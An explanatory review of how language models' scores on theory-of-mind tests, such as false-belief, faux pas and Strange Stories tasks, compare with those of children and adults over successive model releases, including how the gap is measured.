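# How fast language models have closed the gap with humans on theory-of-mind tests

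## Theory of mind, its tests and what a gap means

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behavior. It lets someone infer that a friend beside a closed window who says "it's a bit hot in here" probably wants the window open. The term comes from a 1978 article on whether chimpanzees have this ability, and psychologists have since built dozens of tests of it, many of them for young children. Since 2022, researchers have given those tests and many new ones to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Scores have risen quickly, but the rate depends a good deal on the test, on which people supply the human score, and on how the gap is calculated.

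### Two stories about false beliefs

Most of the tests derive from the false-belief task, in which a character believes something untrue and the respondent must predict what the character will do based on that belief rather than the facts. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The respondent must then say where Sally will look for it when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move, though it is tempting to say the box, where the marble really is.

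The other classic story uses a misleading container. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) describes a version in which a child sees a crayon box, says that it holds crayons, then opens it and finds candies. The child must then say what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. The correct answer is crayons, and candies is the tempting wrong answer. Language models read the same kind of story as plain text. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used a bag full of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label.

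The belief has to be false because otherwise a respondent could answer correctly without considering it. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, a respondent could ignore Sally, report where the marble is, and be right. That version is still useful as a true-belief control, a near-identical story in which the character knows the facts, because it identifies respondents who have learned by rote to name the first container.

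Psychologists have proposed two conditions for a valid test, which de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) repeat for language models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. The mental state in question must differ from the respondent's own, and the respondent must not be able to pass by any process easier than attributing mental states. The Sally story meets the first condition, but it is much less clear that it meets the second. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and found a group of internal components that track any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. The same signature appeared when the story was about an out-of-date photograph and involved no one's beliefs. The model may also have mechanisms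 specific to beliefs, but the result means that a model can match people on this task without using the process people are thought to use.

### When children pass

Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that children improve gradually on these tests. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They reached 50% correct at about 44 months and did reliably better than chance from about 48 months. Each extra year of age multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.94. That puts children at roughly 59% correct on their fourth birthday, around the age they are usually said to pass, and at about 75% at 56 months.

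Children of three and a half or younger scored below chance because they kept choosing the place where the object really was. The object-transfer and container stories were about equally hard. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, has since found that three-year-olds do better on the container task when asked what they themselves thought before the box was opened, while older children do better when asked about somebody else.

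### Beliefs about beliefs

The order of belief is the number of beliefs nested in a question. "Where is the marble?" is zero-order. "Where does Sally think it is?" is first-order, and "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks it is?" is second-order. Reasoning at the second order or above is usually called higher-order theory of mind.

*Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses a story in which questions of different orders have different answers. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. Later, while neither child is in the room, their mother finds the chocolate and puts it in the TV stand. The second-order question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look.

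- The drawer is the second-order answer, and the right one: Ayla believes that Murat missed the move.
- The toy box is where Murat will in fact look, so a child who gives this answer has stopped at the first order.
- The TV stand is where the chocolate is, which is the zero-order answer.

Without the mother, the first-order and zero-order answers would both be "toy box" and would be indistinguishable. Of the answers from 72 children aged five and six, 17% were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% zero-order, so most of these children were considering what Murat believed but not what another character thought he believed. Children generally pass second-order tasks one to three years after first-order ones. Difficulty depends on nesting and also on the question's effective order, which is the number of distinct story events needed to determine the successive beliefs.

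### Whose score is the human score

A gap is the human baseline minus the model's score on the same items under the same scoring rule. Parity means the two scores are equal. Studies use three kinds of human baseline, each the score of a particular group of people.

Some studies compare models with children of a stated age, often without testing any children themselves. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) points out that Kosinski compared models with children from past studies. The two groups therefore did not answer the same items, and the gap between them is only a rough estimate. Children of the same age also perform differently across countries. In the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, Australian children had 2.27 times the odds of success of American children, a difference equal to about nine months of development. Matching six-year-olds is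 also a low bar on a task that most five-year-olds pass.

The second kind, and the most common in recent work, is adults paid to answer online. They mostly work alone and unwatched, and some of their mistakes are not about minds. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people, 250 of whom took the main set of tests. On newly written false-belief stories, 5 of 51 people made an error, typically because they left out the location and wrote something like "He'll look in the room". The team also gave 757 people altered stories, such as ones with transparent containers, that earlier critics had used to trip up models. The critics had assumed that the changes would not affect people, but people failed half of the stories too. Assuming a human score of 100% would therefore have produced a large gap that overstated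 the real difference between models and people.

The third kind, screened or supervised adults, is rarer. Screening may only mean dropping people who fail some check. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 613 people who remained after exclusions, each of whom had read one short passage and completed its last sentence. These participants were right 82.7% of the time, against 74.5% for the best of 41 fairly small open models, a gap of 8.2 points. But the passages are simple, and a supervised adult with a reason to concentrate might well get nearly all of them right. Against a baseline of 100%, the gap for the same model would be 25.5 points, about three times as large.

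Both figures are correct. Comparing a model with the lower baseline shows whether it does as well as ordinary respondents do in practice, and comparing it with the higher one shows whether it does as well as people can. The higher baseline is usually more relevant to a safety argument, but researchers measure it less often.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of test items. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews two results for GPT-4, which scored about level with six-year-olds on one set of purpose-written stories and about ten points below people on another.

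### Three ways to measure closing

Take an invented case. People score 90% on a test. One model scores 60%, and a model released twelve months later scores 80%.

The gap has shrunk by 20 percentage points, from 30 to 10. The share of errors removed is the drop in the error rate divided by the old error rate. The error rate fell from 40% to 20%, so the newer model removed half of the errors. Months to parity is the time from a chosen starting model to the first model that matches the human baseline. No model in this example has matched it yet, so we have to extrapolate. At a steady 20 points a year, closing the last 10 points would take another six months, for a total of 18.

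The estimate of six months to parity depends on the scale used. Wellman and colleagues fitted their age trend to the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion correct, rather than to raw percentages, because the logit turns the curve of scores against age into a straight line. On that scale the three scores become 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20, and the remaining gap takes ten months to close instead of six. Two data points are too few to show which scale is right, so the number of months to parity is reliable only once parity has been reached.

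Chance distorts all three measures. Nearly all the children's tasks offer two options, so random guessing would score 50% on average. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, a score of 60% means that it knows 20% of them, and 80% means that it knows 60%, so a 20-point gain in score reflects a 40-point gain in knowledge. If all the errors are guesses, correcting for chance doesn't change the share of errors removed (the share of answers the model doesn't know falls from 80% to 40%, which is still a reduction of half). But some errors aren't guesses. A model that always names the object's real location scores 0% on false-belief stories, and a successor that guesses at random would remove half the errors without understanding false beliefs. Months to parity can't be extrapolated from a run of models that all score 50%, even if they are improving in ways the score doesn't show.

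Scoring rules can also make success by guessing less likely. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 prompts correctly. If each prompt were a coin toss, a guesser would solve one task in 65,536. A model that answered 96% of prompts correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would solve 52% of the tasks.

Gaps are also hard to interpret near the maximum score. If people score 98% and a model scores 95%, the 3-point gap looks negligible even if the model's mistakes are serious. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, but on a 100-item test that is a single question, which may well be badly worded. That question can determine whether parity is dated to one model or to the next, which may come many months later. Logits do not help here, since a perfect score has no finite logit; Sobel had to enter 0.99 for one group of children who got everything right. Once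 the leading models all score this high, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates them. The most useful things a paper can report are the raw scores, the chance level and the models' dates, because readers can calculate all three measures from them.

### The models, by date

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it largely by rewarding correct answers to problems a computer can check. An ordinary model can write out steps if the user asks, but a reasoning model does so by default, often at great length.

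| Released | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI |
| November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | OpenAI |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 (the "turbo" chat version) | OpenAI |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1 (preview version) | OpenAI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
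| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely available reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5 are also reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lets the user switch reasoning on or off, which makes it useful for comparing results with and without reasoning.

Early model names are inconsistent. Kosinski classified text-davinci-003 as GPT-3.5 in the first version of his study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), but as GPT-3 in the later version. Papers also come out after the models they test, sometimes long after. Sahin and colleagues published a study in November 2026 that mainly used a model from September 2024. Any count of months should therefore start from the model's release, not the paper's publication.

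As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. GPT-6 Sol was never the strongest model. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* that even the upgraded Sol only nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, so a test score for GPT-6 Sol probably understates what the best model of its generation could do.

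## False-belief tasks given to successive models

### GPT-3

GPT-3 could identify where an object was in a short story, but it did little better than chance at identifying where a character thought the object was. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested it on ToMi, a large set of computer-generated stories modelled on the Sally story, with irrelevant sentences added to make them less predictable. Each question has two possible answers, the object's old location and its new one, so guessing would score 50%. After seeing a few worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 got 90–100% of the factual questions right but at most 60% of the questions about beliefs.

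The team also used SocialIQa, a set of three-option questions about everyday situations. GPT-3 scored 55%, more than 30 points below humans, and often mixed up the people in the questions. One item describes Aubrey babysitting Tracy's children over the summer and asks what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which would make sense for Aubrey, but the right answer was that Tracy would want to show her appreciation. GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main character than about anyone else.

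Smaller versions of GPT-3 did only slightly worse, and Sap and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was probably not the best route to social intelligence. They suspected that the training text was part of the problem, because writers leave out much of the ordinary social knowledge their readers already have, and a model trained only on text is never exposed to a listener's reactions. They expected other large models to do about as badly, although Google's PaLM had already reached 73% on SocialIQa.

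Seven months later, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) reported in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* that GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of a sample of 400 SocialIQa questions. Most of a 30-point gap had therefore closed in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the two teams posed the questions somewhat differently. Progress on ToMi was slower. GPT-4 scored 70% on a mixture of factual and belief questions. GPT-3.5 did equally well overall but answered only 46% of the false-belief questions correctly.

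GPT-3 came closer to people on passages that researchers wrote by hand. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 12 storylines and varied each in 16 ways. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, either while Sean watches or while he is in the kitchen. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the". Both containers are mentioned equally often, so counting words doesn't reveal the answer. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 gave the correct container the higher probability in 74.5% of passages. The 613 human participants scored 82.7%, and the later study of 41 open models used the same participants' answers.

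The eight-point gap between GPT-3 and humans depends heavily on which participants the researchers counted. They recruited 1,156 people and excluded 513 for failing at least one of two questions about where the object really was. If they had excluded only the people who named neither container, the human score would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The stricter rule is probably better, because the team fixed it in advance and three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither container, which looks like inattention.

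GPT-3's answers also depended on the wording. It favored the old container after "thinks" and the new one after "goes to get", whatever Sean had seen. People may well write "thinks" mostly when somebody is mistaken, so a model could easily learn this pattern from text. What Sean had seen did affect GPT-3's answers, though much less than it affected people's.

### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski covers the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by giving 40 false-belief tasks to eleven models, the oldest from 2018. Half of the tasks use mislabeled containers and half use objects that someone moves. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021. The models' training data predates September 2021, so it is unlikely to include these stories, though it surely included similar ones.

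Each task consists of eight stories. In one task, John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box and closes that. John comes home wanting to play with the cat. Three true-belief controls change as little of this as possible:

- John is still in the room when Mark moves the cat.
- Mark calls John to tell him that the cat is now in the box, and John believes him.
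- Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it and puts it back.

The other four stories repeat these with the basket and the box swapped. After each story the model completes two sentences, one about where the cat is and one about where John will look. That makes 16 prompts, and the model has to get all of them right to solve the task.

The small models and the older ones solved no tasks. The table shows the other models' scores, and its last column converts each score into an accuracy on single prompts.

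| Model | Tasks solved | Single prompts right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (January 2022) | 5% | 83% |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 75% | 98% |

The conversion assumes that a model has the same probability *p* of getting each prompt right and that its errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the model solves a task with probability *p*¹⁶, so *p* is the sixteenth root of the share of tasks solved. This gives a *p* of 0.904 for a model that solves 20% of tasks and 0.982 for one that solves 75%.

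On these assumptions, a gain of about 8 points on single prompts produced the 55-point jump from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies differences near the top of the scale and hides them near the bottom. A model that got 70% of prompts right would solve only about one task in 300, so the older models' zeros could hide a lot of improvement. The 8-point gain is still substantial, because it would have cut the error rate by about four-fifths, from 9.6% to 1.8%.

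The errors are probably not independent. The 16 prompts share their characters and most of their wording, and a model that misreads a story will often misread the swapped version too. The prompts also differ in difficulty, since half of them concern only the facts. The tasks differ in difficulty as well. GPT-4 solved 90% of those with mislabeled containers but 60% of those with moved objects.

If errors cluster, the same task scores can come from quite different accuracies on individual prompts. If each model got half of the prompts wrong in every task it failed, text-davinci-003 got 60% of all prompts right and GPT-4 got 87.5%, a gain of more than 27 points. If each failed task contained a single error, the figures are 95% and 98.4%, a gain of about 3 points. Counting only the four prompts for the false-belief story and its swapped version, text-davinci-003 solved 60% of the tasks. Independent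 errors would predict 67%, so the simple calculation that assumes independence is not far off for that model, though it can't show which prompts the model got wrong.

Kosinski says GPT-4's score of 75% matches that of six-year-olds. That comparison mixes scoring rules, because studies of children rarely require 16 correct answers in a row. The age is also imprecise, since the curve Wellman and colleagues fitted to those studies reaches 75% before age five and passes 90% before six.

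### Stories with the false belief taken out

The first version of Kosinski's paper, from February 2023, had no true-belief controls, and text-davinci-003 solved 90% of its tasks. The same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two of the stories in eight ways, each of which should change the answer.

In one altered story, Sam comes across a clear plastic bag for the first time. It is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and she reads the label. She can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her, but text-davinci-003 gave a 95% probability that she believes the bag contains chocolate.

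The same model did better at completing a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, favoring popcorn by 58% to 36%. Ullman initially reported that the model got this wrong too, but later attributed the error to an accidental double space in the prompt, which had changed the answer to chocolate.

The table lists all eight alterations. The last column is the probability that text-davinci-003 assigned to the wrong answer when completing a sentence about what the character believes.

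| Item | What changes | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| 1B | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| 1C | A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
| 1D | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| 2A | The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| 2B | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| 2C | Mark calls John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% |
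| 2D | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine got a hundred small products right, such as 5 × 5, but failed completely on 213 × 261, the failure would suggest that it had memorized a table and had no general method. Its 99% average would not mean that it had learned 99% of multiplication.

Eight stories picked by a critic can't show how common the errors are, so Shapira and colleagues applied the same changes to every one of Kosinski's stories that they fitted. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original moved-object stories, but 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the object was on the containers instead of in them. The older text-davinci-002 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two changes.

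The older model did not necessarily understand more. In both kinds of altered story the right answer is where the object now is, so a model that habitually named the real location would do well without considering what anyone can see. The sets are also small (71.4% is five out of seven). The zeros do show that GPT-4 applied the false-belief answer very consistently, including where it was wrong.

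Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations. People seldom write down unsurprising things, so stories in which someone looks for an object and finds it where it plainly is may be rare in the training text. Developers also train chat models to be cooperative, which may lead the models to treat every detail as relevant, so that a label mentioned in the story influences their answer even if the character can't read it.

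### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski answers that a few failures on two selected tasks do not show how often a model succeeds. Failures can also have causes unrelated to theory of mind. Poor children once got an intelligence-test item wrong because they did not know the word "regatta", and a model may likewise fail because it does not understand what "transparent" implies.

Still, the criticism changed the study. Kosinski revised the stories on reviewers' advice, which cut text-davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and then added the true-belief controls, which cut it to 20%. The model failed at least one control on two-thirds of the tasks it had still seemed to solve, so Ullman was largely right about it. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75% under both changes together, so shortcuts can explain much less of its success.

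But the new controls leave out the changes GPT-4 had failed on, such as a transparent container or an object left in plain view. In Kosinski's controls, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, or John stays in the room during the move. This is how slightly different versions of GPT-4 could score 75% in one study and 0% on parts of another. They did well when the story had the character witness the crucial event and badly when they had to work out what the character would see.

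### From seeing to knowing

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) directly tested Kosinski's suggestion about transparency. They took 14 stories with a mislabeled transparent container and spelled out one more fact at a time. They ran each version 20 times on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50%.

| What the story states | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
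|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

The improvement in the last row might have come from the extra words, or from any mention of what was in the character's mind, so the team tried two more endings on GPT-4. It scored 27% when the ending said the character recognized what the label said, and 56% when it said she "visualized" what was inside. Both scores were higher than the original 20%, so length and mental vocabulary explain part of the gain, but far from all of it.

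Keller and Eisenmann read this as evidence that many of the errors come from a poor grasp of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. The results only partly support this. The purely physical rewordings, which explain that people can see through the container, had no effect. GPT-4 recovered only when the researchers wrote that the character recognized the contents, which nearly gives away what she believes. Pi and colleagues themselves describe the step from looking to recognizing as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind.

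They also point out that memorization is unlikely to explain GPT-4's improvement, since their reworded stories were no closer to the classic ones than the versions it failed. So GPT-4 could use the information that a character knew what was in a container, but it did not reliably infer this from what she could see. People find this kind of story hard too. In a study by Strachan and colleagues, human participants failed half of the altered stories.

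### New alterations for reasoning models

Ullman declined to publish a large set of altered stories because future models could train on it, and apologized for the eight already published. To avoid this problem, de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles in January 2026. They tested four reasoning models, GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini (a small model from xAI), and also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. Each item has two questions. A correct answer with sound reasoning earned full marks, and an answer that was close, or that the model later corrected, earned half. The first column of scores averages the items on which the models mostly succeeded.

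| Model | 1A, 1B, 1C, 1D and 2C | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 20% on stories about transparent containers with misleading labels. DeepSeek-R1, released 19 months later, got full marks on item 1A, a new story of the same kind. The improvement is large, but it is only a rough guide to timing because the stories differ and there is only one new item.

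Reasoning seems to help mainly by making models more reliable. In item 1D, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held Nike shoes because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer and correctly explained that Jake had just packed the toys. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps models find answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new kind of social reasoning.

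Almost every model failed items 2A and 2B. In 2A, Adu leaves a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it to an aquarium. In 2B, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The questions are where Adu will look for the flower, and where he thinks it is, after he comes back into the room. The intended answers are the aquarium in 2A and the suitcase in 2B, because he would see the flower as soon as he came in.

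De Haan and colleagues suggest that these items require a mental picture of the room, which comes easily to people but not to models that work in words. The summary of Claude's reasoning on 2B correctly lists every movement of the flower, describes the story as a classic false-belief task, and concludes that Adu will look on the chest, but it never addresses whether the flower is in view. A simpler explanation therefore seems to be that Claude recognized a familiar puzzle and gave the familiar solution, though de Haan and colleagues reject that reading.

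The items are also open to criticism. Neither story mentions Adu looking around, whereas John does look around the room in Ullman's version of 2B. Both stories also state that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader could take the questions to be about the moment when Adu walks in, before he has noticed anything, and answer "the chest". The study has no human baseline for these items, and people's results on earlier altered stories suggest that they may not score 100%. The zeros therefore show that the models disagreed with the answer key, but the size of any gap with people is unknown. The models tested date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of December 2026.

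There is better evidence that some reasoning models find false beliefs where there are none. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results on a reworded version of ToMi. The preview version of o1 got every false-belief question right but only 36% of the true-belief questions. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief questions. The overall scores, 68% for o1-preview and 59.5% for GPT-4o, suggest a modest improvement but don't show that the two models erred mostly on different types of question.

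### The curse of knowledge

On false-belief tasks, human adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that somebody else will look there, a mistake psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested language models for it in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026).

The story has four colored containers in a row. Alice puts her violin in the blue one and goes outside. Her sister Beth moves the violin and then rearranges the containers, so that the red one now stands where the blue one was. The respondent gives the percentage chance that Alice will look first in each container. In one version the respondent learns only that the violin is in a different container, in another that it is in the red one, and in a third that it is in the purple one. Alice's belief is the same throughout, so any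 difference in the answers between versions must come from what the respondent knows.

Yongsatianchot compared the models with adults from a 2007 study by the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. People who knew which container held the violin gave that container an estimate 11 points higher. There was a further effect of 15 points when the container was also a plausible place to look, as the red one was because of its position. GPT-5 showed no such bias, giving the blue container close to 100% in every version at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

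The two older models made different mistakes from the one humans make. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container a probability of only 12–35%, because it spread its estimates over the places where the violin might be and ignored what Alice believed. GPT-4o gave it 43% when it didn't know the violin's new location and about 77% when it did, so extra knowledge made it more accurate, the reverse of the curse of knowledge. Some of its remaining errors came from assuming that Alice would go to where the blue container used to stand. GPT-5, released 15 months after GPT-4o, didn't make these errors on this task.

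It is less clear that GPT-5 has matched people on this task, because there are no official correct percentages. People gave the blue container between 59% and 71%, depending on the version. GPT-5's near-certainty describes well what Alice should do if she remembers the color, but it doesn't closely match human judgment.

Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how the average participant would respond. GPT-5 predicted that people would give the blue container 80–85%, which allowed for some human error but too little. Its written reasoning mentioned in 15–21% of cases that participants' own knowledge might distort their answers. It cited published research in 46–62% of cases, usually for the finding that 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those figures generally come from simpler tasks with two containers.

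## Test batteries taken by both people and models

False-belief stories cover only part of theory of mind. Someone who can work out where Sally will look may still miss a hint or take sarcasm literally. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) point out in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* that people's scores on one test often don't correlate with their scores on another, and that no single test reliably predicts how well a person copes socially. Psychologists therefore combine several tests into a battery. Several teams have now given batteries to language models, and most of these teams also tested people on the same items.

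### What the tests ask

Besides false-belief stories, the batteries mostly use five kinds of test.

- **Irony.** A character makes a remark, and the respondent says whether the character meant it.
- **Hinting.** A short scene ends with an indirect request. The respondent has to give both the meaning of the remark and what the speaker wants done.
- **Faux pas.** Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains in Jill's bedroom are horrible, but Jill has only just bought them. The respondent has to realize that Jill would be hurt and that Lisa did not know the curtains were new.
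- **Strange Stories.** The respondent explains why a character says something that isn't literally true. In one story, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and tells her parents that she is very happy with them. A full explanation earns two points and a partial one earns one.
- **Recursive beliefs.** The respondent judges statements such as "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where the shop was". The best-known version, the Imposing Memory test, also has questions about plain facts of similar complexity, which help to separate trouble with beliefs from trouble remembering the story.

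### Six experiments on GPT-3

Jones and colleagues built EPITOME, a battery of six experiments. They wanted to know how well a model could do after learning from text alone, so they mainly tested the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that adjusts a model using people's ratings of answers. For false belief, they reused the passages and the 613 human answers from the earlier study by Trott and colleagues. The smallest human sample was 28 students, for the Strange Stories.

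| Experiment | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 83% | 74% |
| Recursive beliefs, up to seven levels | 84% | 73% |
| Feelings of characters in a Hemingway story | 46% | 62% |
| Strange Stories | 86% | 83% |
| Indirect requests | 63% | 50% |
| What "some" implies | 59% | 25% |
| What a number implies | 73% | 45% |

The last two rows are versions of one experiment. In the "some" version, David orders three pizzas, looks at all of them, and reports that some have cheese in the crust. A listener can infer that not all of them do. If David has looked at only two, that inference no longer holds, so the listener has to consider what David knows. GPT-3 did very badly here. People were not especially good at the "some" version either, perhaps because "some" could refer to the pizzas David had seen or to all three.

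GPT-3's score did not differ significantly from the human average on the Hemingway story, the Strange Stories or the indirect requests. The result for indirect requests doesn't show parity, because the study was too small for a 13-point difference in scores to reach significance. In the indirect-request passages, someone remarks, for example, that a room is cold when the heater is broken. A speaker who knows about the heater is probably just complaining, while one who doesn't may be asking somebody to turn it on. GPT-3 classified every remark as a request, which was right exactly half the time. What the speaker knew affected people's answers but had no significant effect on GPT-3's.

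Reading comprehension can explain much of GPT-3's lead on the Hemingway story. GPT-3 answered all the factual questions about the story correctly, which only a quarter of the participants did. That quarter averaged 57% on the questions about feelings, close to GPT-3's 62%.

On questions about recursive beliefs, GPT-3 did no better than chance beyond five levels, though it stayed above chance on control questions of the same depth. People stayed above chance on the belief questions at all seven levels.

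### Eleven models and 73 schoolchildren

Max van Duijn, Bram van Dijk and colleagues at Leiden University compared models with children in a 2023 study, reprinted as a chapter of van Dijk's *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025). They tested four base models, trained only to predict text, and seven instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions. The children came from two Dutch schools. The 37 aged seven and eight took first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories, and the 36 aged nine and ten took the Imposing Memory test.

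For the Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories, a correct answer earned one point and a good explanation earned up to two more. The team also gave the models two new versions of each story, one with different names and objects and one with a completely new plot.

GPT-4 did best overall. It was close to perfect on the Strange Stories and was the only model to stay above the children's average on the Imposing Memory test at every order after the first. Most of the larger instruction-tuned models beat the children on first-order Sally-Anne stories, but only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also beat them on second-order ones. Both fell well below the children when the second-order story had a completely new plot, though new plots made almost no difference to the larger models on the Strange Stories.

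Beating the Leiden children was easier than it sounds because their scores were low. They averaged 45% on the first-order Sally-Anne test and 23% on the second-order one, although most children pass first-order tasks years earlier. They had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, and two-thirds of the marks were for the explanation, so a child who typed only the right place scored 33%.

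No base model matched the children overall. The team suggests that instruction tuning rewards models for taking the other person's perspective, much as people reward children for communicating cooperatively. The effect of instruction tuning is hard to separate from that of the test format, because base models handle questions poorly and the researchers had to give them unfinished sentences instead.

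### GPT-4 against adults

Strachan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with adults. In April 2023 they gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 five tests, each in 15 separate chats, and later did the same with Meta's open model Llama 2. About 50 people took each test. In the table, "level" means no significant difference from people, except on the false-belief test, where it means that people and models all scored close to 100%.

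| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (largest version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Level | Level | Level |
| Irony | Above people | Below | Below |
| Hinting | Above people | Level | Below |
| Strange Stories | Above people | Level | Below |
| Faux pas | Below | Far below | Above people |

On the faux pas test, GPT-4 scored about 60% and people about 90%, but Llama 2, the weakest model on everything else, got every item right in all but one of its runs.

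The score depended on one question, which in the curtain story is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is "no" in every story. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but on this question it usually replied that the story didn't make it clear. Only two of 349 responses stated that the character did know. GPT-4's usual reply was, strictly speaking, defensible because the story never mentions what Lisa knew, but people assume that a friend wouldn't knowingly be so rude.

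### Whether GPT-4 lacked the inference

Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons for GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. It might generate the right explanation but be unable to rank it above the others. Or it might identify the most likely explanation but not commit to it.

The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. With this wording, GPT-4 got every item right, which suggests it could make the inference and rank the possibilities. GPT-3.5 also improved a lot, though it still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

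This was not conclusive, because "didn't know" was still always the right answer, so a model that assumed everybody was ignorant would have scored 100%. The team therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was awkward and wrote poetry at school, meets his old classmate Amanda at a reunion. In the faux pas ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he won't turn up. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she recognizes him. Each of 900 new participants answered one item.

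GPT-4's answers changed with the ending in the same direction as people's. Llama 2 did not distinguish the neutral ending from the one implying knowledge, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. Its perfect score on the original test therefore probably came from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know.

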